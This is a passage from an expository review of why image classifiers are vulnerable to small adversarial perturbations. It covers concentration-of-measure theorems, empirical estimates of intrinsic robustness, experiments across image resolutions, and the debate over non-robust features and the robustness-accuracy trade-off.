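Adversarial training made the CIFAR-10 network ten times harder to attack, but its robustness was still only a fiftieth of the theorem's upper limit. Part of that gap may exist because the limit is loose. The SVHN networks came within a factor of three of the limit when the researchers measured changes to z instead of changes to the picture, which removes the generator's smoothness from the calculation. Another part of the gap is avoidable. Fawzi and colleagues prove that a classifier can give every picture the label it assigns to the nearest generated picture without changing its accuracy on generated pictures. An unrestricted attack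 then needs a change at least half as large as an attack that must end on a generated picture. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the unrestricted attack needed a change only about a thirtieth as large, so most of the network's fragility to unrestricted attacks did not follow from the theorem.

### The same theorems applied to people

These theorems hold for every way of dividing up the pictures, so they hold for the way people divide them if the assumptions about the data are true and human judgment counts as a function from pictures to labels.

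Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, describe a set-up that would turn human perception into a classifier. A person sits in a room with a monitor and gives each picture one label or none. A computer stores the first answer for each picture and repeats it if the same picture comes up again. The storage matters because a person may give different answers to the same borderline picture on different days. According to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), human perception is "stochastic, sequence dependent and does not provide gradients".

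Dai and Gifford assume that the person leaves at least half of all possible pictures unlabelled, since most of them look like static. A theorem they prove by counting pictures then implies that, for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, more than 99% of the labelled pictures can be made unlabelled by changing at most 633 of the 150,528 colour values. This result needs no assumption about the density of photographs, but it establishes little about them because it gives every possible picture equal weight. The labelled pictures include all the barely recognisable ones, so clear photographs could all belong to the remaining 1%.

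The guaranteed change is also milder than what attackers do to networks. The 2023 paper on human perception describes a targeted adversarial example for people, such as a photograph of bananas changed slightly so that an observer would see a crocodile. Dai and Gifford's theorem guarantees only that the picture can lose its label. The targeted theorem would guarantee that a small change could turn the picture into a "crocodile" if that label filled a fixed share of the cube, but people leave most of the cube unlabelled. If the share shrinks exponentially with n, the extra distance ε<sub>0</sub> grows with √n, as fast as the distance between two random pictures, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the change is small.

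Fawzi and colleagues accept that their theorem covers human vision. They conclude that either some small changes to natural images alter what people see, or no smooth generator with many inputs can describe natural images. Their own generators had only 100 inputs and did not force a choice between the two, because the resulting limits on robustness were large enough for human vision to satisfy.

### An exact copy of human judgment

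Suppose a machine gave every possible picture the label a person would give it. Its boundaries between labels would match the person's, and under the theorems' assumptions nearly every picture would be close to a boundary. An attacker could change the machine's label with a small perturbation, but the person's label would change at the same point. This would count as a successful attack even though the machine and the person agreed on every picture.

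Dai and Gifford analyse a classifier that adds up all the colour values in a picture and checks whether the total is more than half the maximum. If the concept to be learned is "bright" as opposed to "dark", this classifier makes no errors. The distance from a random picture to the boundary has a typical size of 1/√12, or 0.29, in any number of dimensions, and half of all pictures are within 0.20 of the boundary. When a small change flips the label, the new label is still correct, because the picture has gone from slightly bright to slightly dark. Dai and Gifford also prove that for pictures stored with a fixed number of bits per value, no classifier can be more robust than this one by more than a constant factor. Bastounis and colleagues give a similar example on the sphere, where a rule that separates the northern hemisphere from the southern makes no errors, yet a small change can flip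 its label at almost every point.

A change of prediction is therefore a failure of concept alignment only if the human label stays the same or changes to something other than the new prediction. The cube theorem omits the condition that Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity. If a classifier makes no errors, every adversarial example that the theorem guarantees is a picture whose true label has changed too.

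### Copies that are not exact

Defenders of the impossibility claim can answer that no trained network copies human classification exactly. Its boundaries differ from the human ones, so it misclassifies the pictures that lie between them, and concentration of measure applies to this set of errors. For random strings of 10,000 zeros and ones, Diochnos and colleagues calculated that an attacker can raise the error rate from 1% to 99% by flipping about 234 positions. Testing cannot rule out a small error set either. The network that made no mistakes on 20 million points from the concentric spheres still misclassified other points on them.

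This answer restores the conclusion that almost every input is close to a mismatch, but the mismatches may be trivial. Suppose a program learns the brightness rule with slightly wrong weights, which tilt its boundary 1.8 degrees from the true one. In 3,072 dimensions, it mislabels about 1% of random pictures. Half of all pictures are within about 0.19 of one it mislabels, because an attacker only has to cross one of the two boundaries and stop before the other. But the resulting picture is typically only 0.006 from the true boundary. Its average brightness differs from mid-grey by a few hundredths of a step on the 255-step scale, and no person could tell which side of the boundary it was on.

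The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues on shared perturbations supports the same conclusion. If two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of generated pictures, and no label is too common, then for at least 81% of pictures there is a single change of length 2L that alters both classifiers' labels. If a network and a person met these conditions, most pictures would have a small change that alters the label each of them gives. The theorem does not rule out a shorter change that alters only the network's label.

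The altered peacock photograph that a network called a scorpion is a different kind of mismatch, because people see an obvious peacock before and after the change. Concentration alone cannot explain this mismatch, because it would have to put nearly every picture close to the network's errors without also putting it close to a human boundary. If photographs are concentrated and no human class holds more than half of them, nearly every photograph is also close to one that people would label differently, within the same distance guaranteed for the network's errors.

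If human labels for most photographs are stable at the distances where the theorems guarantee errors, then photographs do not satisfy the theorems' assumptions, and the network's mistakes need another explanation. But human labels may not be that stable. An attacker finds a network's weak points by computing gradients, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgment, so small changes that would alter a person's label could exist without anyone having found them.

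## Do real images meet the theorems' assumptions?

The cube theorem assumes that no class is packed too densely into one part of the cube. The theorems about error sets assume that almost every image lies close to any reasonably large set. Researchers have tested both assumptions on real images, and neither seems to hold well enough for the theorems to explain why today's networks are fragile.

### When a robust classifier can exist

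A class is localised if nearly all its probability lies in a region of exponentially small volume. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. (They call such classes "concentrated", which is a different property from concentration of measure.)

Their theorem assumes that the pictures lie inside a ball of radius 1, a little way from its surface. Suppose a classifier correctly labels all but a fraction δ of pictures, even after any change of length up to ε. Then at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a set of volume at most Ce<sup>−εn</sup>, where C is the volume of the region the classifier assigns to that class.

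To prove this, let A be that region, and let its core be the points that stay in A after every change of length up to ε. Adding all these changes to all the core's points gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which also gave the short proof of concentration on the sphere, limits how large the core can be. It implies that the nth root of A's volume is at least the nth root of the core's volume plus the nth root of the volume of a ball of radius ε. The last term is ε times the nth root of the unit ball's volume, and A is no larger than the unit ball. Therefore

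$$\mathrm{vol}(A)^{1/n}\ge \mathrm{vol}(\text{core})^{1/n}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{vol}(A)^{1/n}$$

$$\mathrm{vol}(\text{core})\le(1-\varepsilon)^n\,\mathrm{vol}(A)\le e^{-\varepsilon n}\,\mathrm{vol}(A)$$

Every picture that the classifier labels robustly is in the core of its class's region, so at least one class has all but δ of its probability in a core.

This condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because a shape in 3,072 dimensions can have a tiny volume and still be wide. If we shrink the CIFAR-10 cube to fit inside the unit ball, the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes about 0.018, and the condition allows the core at most about 10<sup>−24</sup> of its region's volume. But a cube with sides of 0.98 fills only about 10<sup>−27</sup> of a cube with sides of 1, so a class could meet the condition and still stretch almost all the way across.

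Localisation is also not enough for robustness, because every class might occupy the same small region. A second theorem adds the condition that the classes are separated. Suppose that each class has a set S<sub>k</sub> that holds all but δ of its probability, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier makes mistakes on at most δ + γ of pictures under changes of length up to ε. This classifier gives label k to every point that is within ε of S<sub>k</sub> and not within ε of any other class's set. If a picture in S<sub>k</sub> is more than 2ε from the other sets, a change of length up to ε leaves it within ε of its own set and more than ε from the rest, so its label stays the same. The proof uses only distances, not volumes, so the robustness comes from the separation between classes.

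Pal and colleagues give an example on the unit sphere, with distances measured along the surface. Class 1 occupies the cap within 0.1 of the pole, and its density at distance θ from the pole is proportional to 1/sin<sup>n−2</sup>θ. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally common. The points at distance θ from the pole form a smaller sphere of radius sin θ, whose surface area is proportional to sin<sup>n−2</sup>θ. The two factors cancel, so a random point from class 1 is equally likely to be at any distance from 0 to 0.1.

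Suppose the classifier's boundary follows the edge of the cap. An attacker who can move points by up to ε can push a class 1 point across the boundary if it lies within ε of the edge, and a share ε/0.1 = 10ε of class 1 does. Almost no class 2 points are that close, because nearly all of the sphere lies near the equator. Half of all points are in class 1, so for ε up to 0.1 the attacker succeeds on about 5ε of all points, regardless of the number of dimensions. At ε = 0.05, that is 25%. If the classes were instead the two hemispheres of a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the attacker would succeed on 99% of points with the same ε.

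The sphere version of Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing in this example, because the density of class 1 is unbounded at the pole. The classes become much safer if class 2 is packed around the opposite pole in the same way, reaching as far as the equator. A boundary midway across the gap is then about 0.74 from both classes, and no shorter change can cause a misclassification.

These are existence results and don't provide a training method. Building the classifier in the second proof requires knowing the sets S<sub>k</sub>, which nobody knows for photographs. Pal and colleagues construct a working classifier only for classes that lie near flat, low-dimensional subspaces, and they acknowledge that real data may not have that structure. They think natural images allow a robust classifier mainly because human vision seems to be one.

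### How concentrated are image collections?

Data can be localised and still show concentration of measure. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues have no volume, so both classes are perfectly localised. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier with its boundary at radius 1.15 is robust to every change shorter than 0.15. But in 500 dimensions, if a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, so almost any imperfect classifier is fragile. The error-set theorems therefore need a separate test of how close images are to one another's neighbourhoods, rather than how much volume they fill.

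Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, looked for the least harmful error set, meaning the one with the fewest images within the budget ε of it, among all sets that hold at least a given share of the images. No one can check every set, so for the ℓ∞ norm they considered only sets that consist of everything outside a collection of boxes. Their algorithm finds the images in the densest parts of the data, groups them into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and treats the rest of the space as errors. They then counted the test images in the error set and those within ε of it. They proved that such estimates approach the true minimum if the number of boxes and the number of images grow together in the right proportion.

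Any error set found this way gives an upper limit on the harm that concentration must cause, and a better search can lower that limit. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) searches among half-spaces instead. A half-space error set might be all pictures whose average brightness is above a certain level. The paper tests both methods on bell-curve data in 784 dimensions, where the true answer can be calculated. When the error set had to hold half the points, the smallest possible share of points within the budget of the set was 84.13%. The half-space search found a set with 84.18%, while the box search found none below 100%.

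The table shows the average share of test images in the error set, then the share either in that set or within the budget of it.

| Images and ℓ∞ budget | Best set found with boxes | Best set found with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15%, then 7.24% | 1.25%, then 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 5.72%, then 8.13% | 5.14%, then 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94%, then 18.13% | 5.22%, then 6.28% |
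| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28%, then 28.83% | 5.19%, then 7.34% |

At the standard CIFAR-10 budget, then, concentration does not prevent a classifier with about 5% error from reaching 93.7% robust accuracy. Trained networks were far less robust. Madry and colleagues' robust network misclassified 12.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 52.96% under attack. Even the weaker search, by Mahloujifar and colleagues, found a set with 14.2% of the images that grew to only 29.2%. On MNIST, the half-space results suggest that Madry and colleagues' network, which misclassified 10.7% of images under attack, could have been considerably more robust. It had looked nearly as robust as possible because Mahloujifar and colleagues' limit was 8.3% error under attack. Prescott and colleagues conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' fragility on these images.

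*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) objects that no learning procedure would produce such convenient errors. Its example has two classes, each a round bell-curve cloud of points. The least harmful error set is a half-space on the side of one cloud farthest from the other class. A classifier with this error set would be right about every borderline point and wrong about some of the easiest ones, whereas real classifiers tend to get the easy points right and make their mistakes on borderline ones.

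They therefore restricted the search to error sets that contain enough ambiguous images. Their measure of ambiguity uses CIFAR-10H, a dataset that records how a number of people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images:

$$1-(\text{share choosing the official label})+(\text{share choosing the most popular other label})$$

The score is 0 when everyone chooses the official label and 2 when everyone agrees on a different one. It averages less than 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust networks get wrong. When Zhang and Evans required an average of at least 0.17 over the images a classifier gets wrong, the highest robust accuracy they found for a classifier that mislabels about 8% of unaltered images fell from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66%, and the RobustBench leader now has 73.71%.

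The 82% ceiling is probably too low. It comes from a search through balls and boxes, and switching from boxes to half-spaces had already raised the unrestricted estimate a lot. Ambiguous images also don't account for most of the remaining failures. One robust network in the study failed on 40.5% of test images under attack, but more than 80% of the images score below 0.1, meaning over 90% of people chose the official label. So at least half of that network's failures were on images that people agree about.

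### How little of the cube a class fills

Both CIFAR-10 and MNIST consist of very small pictures. To see what happens as pictures grow, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started from large images and shrank them to several sizes, which changes the number of dimensions and leaves the subject the same. They used three collections:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes.
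- ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the task is to name the generator.

For each class, they drew the smallest box that contained all its pictures, with sides along the principal components (the perpendicular directions in which the class varies most, next most, and so on). If the box has volume V, the localisation rate is λ = −ln(V)/n, so V = e<sup>−λn</sup>. The geometric mean of the box's side lengths is therefore e<sup>−λ</sup>, which is easier to picture than λ.

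| Average rate λ for a class | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For a seed class, the typical side of the box shrinks from 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels to 0.05 at 96 by 96. This is expected, because neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours. Extra pixels add many directions to the space, but the pictures hardly vary along most of them.

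These rates leave the cube theorem with nothing to guarantee. A class confined to a box of volume e<sup>−λn</sup> must have a density of at least e<sup>λn</sup> somewhere, so U is at least that large. The theorem's lower limit on the share of vulnerable pictures, 1 − Ue<sup>−πε²</sup>/(2πε), then stays below zero until πε² is about as large as λn. With λ = 0.80 and n = 3,072, that happens at

$$\varepsilon\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times 3{,}072}{\pi}}\approx 28$$

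Two random points in the cube are 22.6 apart on average, so the theorem would be informative only for changes large enough to replace the picture. At 96 by 96 pixels and λ = 2.91, the required length is about 160, close to the longest distance in the cube, which is 166.

The estimate of λ has a serious weakness because it relies heavily on altered copies of photographs. A box in n dimensions has zero volume unless it is drawn around more than n pictures. A 96 by 96 picture has 27,648 dimensions, but a seed class has only 300 photographs, so the researchers made at least 30,000 pictures per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals. The 300 photographs can vary in at most 299 independent directions, so the box's width in the other 27,349 depends on those operations. The researchers describe the extra pictures as a numerical device and do not claim that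 they represent the class.

A box around a sample can also be much smaller than the class itself. The problem gets worse at higher resolution, because the number of pictures stayed near 30,000 while the number of dimensions rose ninefold. When there are barely more pictures than dimensions, the sample looks flatter than the distribution it came from. For independent bell-curve data, this effect alone would raise λ by nearly 0.4 between the smallest and largest sizes, compared with a measured rise of 2.1 for the seeds. The opposite error occurs if a class lies along a curved surface, because the box around it is then mostly empty and λ is too low.

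However, the conclusion about the cube theorem does not depend on an accurate λ. The formula guarantees something about changes of length 1 in 3,072 dimensions only if λ is below 0.0016, about 1/500 of the estimate. The sampling problems seem unlikely to produce an error that large.

The rates are not evidence that the classes are well separated. When the researchers drew boxes around random samples from each whole collection, those samples were localised too. For ResynthDB at 32 by 32, the rate was 1.17, against 1.28 for an average class, so the sides of a class's box are only about 10% shorter than those of the box for the whole collection. Such a small difference is unsurprising, because all ten generators received the same prompts. The classes easily pass the first of Pal and colleagues' tests, but the second theorem requires separation, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe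 as generally intractable to check for real images. Localisation is also compatible with Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, because a smooth generator can confine its images to a surface with no volume.

### Do larger pictures make networks easier to fool?

Because the cube theorem was uninformative, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues turned to experiments. They trained 192 networks, using four designs, four image sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and the three collections. Each design came in four versions: an ordinary one, an adversarially trained one, one that first compressed the picture as a JPEG, and one that first removed noise. For each network, the team looked for the smallest change that would fool it on each correctly labelled test picture. They then recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per colour value) that was enough to fool the network on 90% of those pictures.

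As image size increased from 64 to 400 pixels, the error per value needed to fool the most robust network at each size fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and over 20-fold on ResynthDB. The researchers call this a curse of dimensionality.

Mean squared error is an average over n values, though, and n is 39 times larger at 400 pixels. A change with the same total ℓ2 length would therefore have a mean squared error 39 times smaller at that size. Multiplying the mean squared error by n and taking the square root gives the total ℓ2 length, which often changes in the opposite direction.

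| Collection and network | Fall in mean squared error, 64 to 400 pixels | ℓ2 length at 64 pixels | ℓ2 length at 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, ordinary CLIP classifier | 10-fold | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| VegSeed, most robust at each size | 15-fold | 2.86 | 4.55 |
| Food-30, adversarially trained ResNet50 | 6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |
| ResynthDB, adversarially trained MobileNet | 342-fold | 0.93 | 0.32 |

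The length rose for every design and version on VegSeed and Food-30 and for half of them on ResynthDB, which is 40 of the 48 combinations of collection, design and version. It fell in seven, all MobileNet or ResNet50 networks, and stayed the same in one. All eight exceptions are on ResynthDB, where the evidence is probably a faint trace left by the generator, and shrinking the picture is likely to destroy much of it.

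Neither measure is simply the right one. Enlarging pictures from 64 to 400 pixels wide also makes the distances between them about six times as long, so a length that only doubles becomes a smaller fraction of those distances. In that relative sense the networks did become more fragile, but more slowly than theory suggests. For classes of bounded density, the cube theorem guarantees the same length in any number of dimensions, which would let the mean squared error fall 39-fold.

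A rival explanation, based on network design, leads to the same prediction. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard designs, before training, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient (the sum of the sizes of its entries) grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. If the entries are of similar size, the gradient's Euclidean length stays constant as dimensions are added, and so does the length of the change needed to fool the network. The data on resolution therefore don't show whether geometry or network design is responsible, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the question open.

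The tenfold fall in mean squared error for the CLIP classifier cannot come from a larger input to the network, because CLIP always receives the same number of values. The researchers trained only a small classifier on the output of CLIP, a network that OpenAI had trained on pictures and text from the web, and left CLIP itself unchanged. A fixed first step resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, enlarging 64-pixel pictures and shrinking 400-pixel ones. A larger original picture does give the attacker more control. With a 64-pixel picture, the attacker can set only 12,288 values, and the enlargement blurs them together. With a 400-pixel picture, the attacker can add patterns as fine as CLIP can detect.

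A simple construction shows that extra pixels do not by themselves force a classifier to be more fragile per pixel. Take a classifier for pictures 256 pixels wide that averages each block of 4 by 4 pixels and passes the result to a 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a change, so fooling this classifier takes at least as much mean squared error as fooling the 64-pixel network directly. On Food-30, fooling the adversarially trained ResNet50 took 3.7 times as much at 64 pixels as at 256. The combined classifier should therefore be about 3.7 times as hard to fool as the ResNet50 trained at 256 pixels, if the 64-pixel network handles averaged pictures as well as the slightly different ones it was trained on.

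Networks trained on smaller images were typically less accurate on unaltered pictures. Large pictures contain fine detail that helps a network find the right label, but an attacker can alter that detail with very small changes. More dimensions allow a network to rely on such detail, but these experiments don't show that it has to.

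## What else could make trained networks fragile?

Concentration of measure seems to allow image classifiers far more robust than current ones, so at least part of current classifiers' fragility must come from training. Researchers have proposed two main explanations. One is that networks learn real patterns in the pictures that people cannot see and that a small change can reverse. The other is that networks store more features than they have dimensions, so disturbing one feature disturbs others.

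### Patterns that predict the label but reverse easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. It might measure how furry the picture looks, or something no person would notice. For a task with two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1, and scale f so that it averages 0 and has variance 1. Two averages then describe the feature:

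$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\qquad\qquad \gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The first, ρ, is positive if the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. The second, γ, is the same average after an attacker makes the most damaging change the budget allows. A robust feature still has a positive γ. A useful non-robust feature has a ρ well above zero but a negative γ, so it predicts the right label on ordinary pictures and the wrong one under attack.

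Ordinary training rewards only the first kind of usefulness, so a tail or a pair of ears has no advantage over an equally predictive texture too faint to see. Ilyas and colleagues therefore attribute adversarial examples to networks' sensitivity to patterns that generalise to new pictures. This would also explain why an attack computed for one network often works on another, since two networks trained on similar pictures would learn many of the same faint patterns.

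### Training on labels that look wrong

If this is right, adversarial perturbations should contain usable information about their target class. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training a network on labels it could predict only from the perturbations.

They took each CIFAR-10 training picture, chose a wrong target class, and attacked the picture within the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 until an ordinary network assigned it to the target. They then changed its label to the target. To a person, a cat labelled "deer" still looks like a cat, so the whole collection appears mislabelled. They chose the targets at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other. Under the fixed rule, every cat became a "deer" and every deer a "dog", so what was visible in the pictures was consistently paired with the wrong class.

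Finally, they trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

| Training pictures and labels | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new network did much better than that, so the perturbations must have included patterns that ordinary pictures of the target class also contain. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would have learned those quirks and failed on ordinary pictures. The results for Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into nine kinds of animal, are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original classes are dogs.

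The team also trained five network designs on the pictures relabelled by the fixed rule. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from these pictures, as we would expect if both effects come from shared non-robust features.

### Removing fragile patterns from the data

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse. For each training picture, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it almost as it did to the training picture. They gave the adjusted picture the training picture's label. Any pattern that the robust network ignored still came from the unrelated picture, so it no longer predicted the label. They then trained a new network on the adjusted pictures, without using any attacks during training.

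| Training method and CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, pictures rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

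Changing only the data raised robust accuracy from zero to about 22%, or to 29% when the team started the rebuilding from random noise instead of unrelated pictures. Rebuilding the pictures using an ordinary network gave no such improvement, so the procedure itself did not cause it. The result rules out any claim that ordinary training produces fragile networks regardless of the data. But training on the rebuilt pictures gave less than half the robustness of adversarial training at this budget, and making them required an adversarially trained network.

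### Objections to the non-robust feature account

Goh (2019) questions the version of the relabelling experiment with random targets in *Robust Feature Leakage*. A perturbation aimed at "cat" may add a faint trace of features that people also use to recognise cats. With random targets, nothing else in the picture predicts the label, so a network could learn from that trace. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this can happen, but point out that the fixed rule controls for it. Under that rule, the visible features strongly predict the wrong class, and a faint trace of the right class's features could not outweigh them. The 43.7% result from the fixed rule is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% from random targets.

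Another objection, from Eric Wallace, was that the new network might be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the new network can't be copying the old one's weights. If it is copying the old one's features, their account predicts this, because copied features would help on ordinary pictures only if they really predicted the label.

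The most damaging objection came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019). To exclude any pattern that networks in general use, Nakkiran built attacks that fool one network while ten others of the same design still give the correct label. The table compares these attacks with ordinary ones. For the last two columns, Nakkiran trained a new network on attacked pictures relabelled by the fixed rule, then recorded how it labelled unaltered test pictures.

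| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools the target network | Fools a newly trained network | Correct labels after relabelled training | Labels shifted by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's attacks fool the target network almost every time but hardly transfer to other networks. A new network trained on the attacked images learns nothing about the target class. Given altered cats labeled "deer", it learns to call cats "deer", as a person would. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing a network's bugs would therefore not be enough. They also noted that their explanation of transfer is consistent with attacks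 that neither transfer nor help a new network learn the target class.

The reply is fair, but it leaves open how robust a network would be if it stopped using non-robust features. Since Nakkiran found a bug near almost every picture within the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, removing the fragile patterns might not make a network much harder to fool. (The ℓ2 budget in these tests was 2.5, five times the standard one.)

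Nakkiran also gave an example of fragility in data that seem to have no fragile patterns. The task is to tell all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of the pictures. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple rule resists changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But a network trained on 10,000 pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, changed its answer on almost every test picture after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, and became fragile because it memorised the wrong labels.

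Nakkiran calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for any robust feature we can invent a fragile function that has the same value on every picture in the data. The experiments are harder to dismiss than the definition, because such functions would not have helped the new networks classify ordinary pictures.

Later work supports the existence of non-robust features but suggests that their usefulness is limited. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on medical pictures and again finds that networks can learn from perturbations alone, even though a specialist would consider every label wrong. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tests whether non-robust features also help networks trained by methods other than labelled classification. *Natural Jammers* (2026) summarises the result as showing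 that these features are shortcuts that help only in labelled training. It also identifies unattacked test pictures on which robust networks do better than standard ones, apparently because non-robust features mislead the standard networks.

### One reliable feature against many weak ones

The relabelling experiments show that networks can use fragile patterns, but not why avoiding those patterns should reduce accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a model in which avoiding them must reduce it. Each input has a label y of +1 or −1 and d + 1 features. One reliable feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is drawn from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

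With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that uses this average is more accurate than one that uses the reliable feature, which is right 95% of the time.

If an attacker can change each feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06, they can move every weak feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the accuracy of the weak features' average falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. Reversing the reliable feature's sign would take a change of more than 1, so a classifier that uses only that feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

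Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer combination of the features avoids this choice. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. The reliable feature points to the wrong label on 5% of inputs, and the classifier can err on at most a fifth of these without exceeding its 1% error rate. So when the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree, it must side with the weak ones at least 80% of the time. An attacker can create the same disagreement on the other 95% of inputs by reversing the weak features. The classifier again sides with them at least 80% of the time, and is now wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 20% of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with an error rate of β on ordinary inputs has a robust accuracy of at most

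$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\beta$$

More training data would not help, because the trade-off is a property of the data's distribution. The training objective does matter. For a standard linear method and a slightly larger η, Tsipras and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives more than 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs but less than 1% under attack. Training on attacked inputs instead gives the classifier with accuracy p on both kinds of input.

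Dimension also matters in this model because the attack needs a change of 6/√d per feature, which becomes less noticeable as the number of weak clues grows. This effect does not depend on errors spreading through the space. Similarly, in the experiments on larger pictures, fine detail improved accuracy and also gave attackers more to alter.

How well the model describes photographs depends mainly on whether they contain a perfectly reliable robust feature, because the limit disappears if p = 1. Human vision suggests that such features exist, but Tsipras and colleagues note that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They tested the model on handwritten digits with linear classifiers. An ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, while a robust one gave those pixels none.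 Allowing ordinary training to use more of the weakly related pixels raised accuracy and lowered robustness, as the model predicts.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a related model that connects fragile features to the shape of the data. Two classes form bell-curve clouds centred at μ and −μ, and the most accurate classifier weights each independent direction by its mean divided by its variance. For example, if direction A has means of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and direction B has means of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the weights are 1 for A and 40 for B.

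| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | Distance from a class's centre to the boundary | Accuracy after changes of length 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 84.1% | 1.00 | 77.3% |
| A and B, best weights | 98.7% | 0.12 | 1.3% |

Because the data hardly vary along direction B, it is very informative, but a tiny change is enough to reverse what it indicates. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation and found that real image classes also vary very little along most directions. The cube theorem therefore doesn't imply that classifiers of these images must be fragile, but networks have many directions in which they could rely on a faint, easily reversed difference between classes. Robust training in this model has the same effect as increasing the variation along every direction, which shrinks the weight of B most.

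In both worked examples, avoiding the fragile clues lowers accuracy, but this isn't always the case. Ilyas and colleagues also describe data for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds an accurate classifier that isn't robust.

### Overlapping directions inside a network

The other main explanation concerns how a network stores features, whatever their origin. Many researchers think of a feature as a direction. Each layer turns the picture into m numbers, which define a point in m dimensions, and the more strongly a feature is present, the farther the point lies along that feature's direction. At most m directions can all be perpendicular to one another, so a network that stores more than m features has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition.

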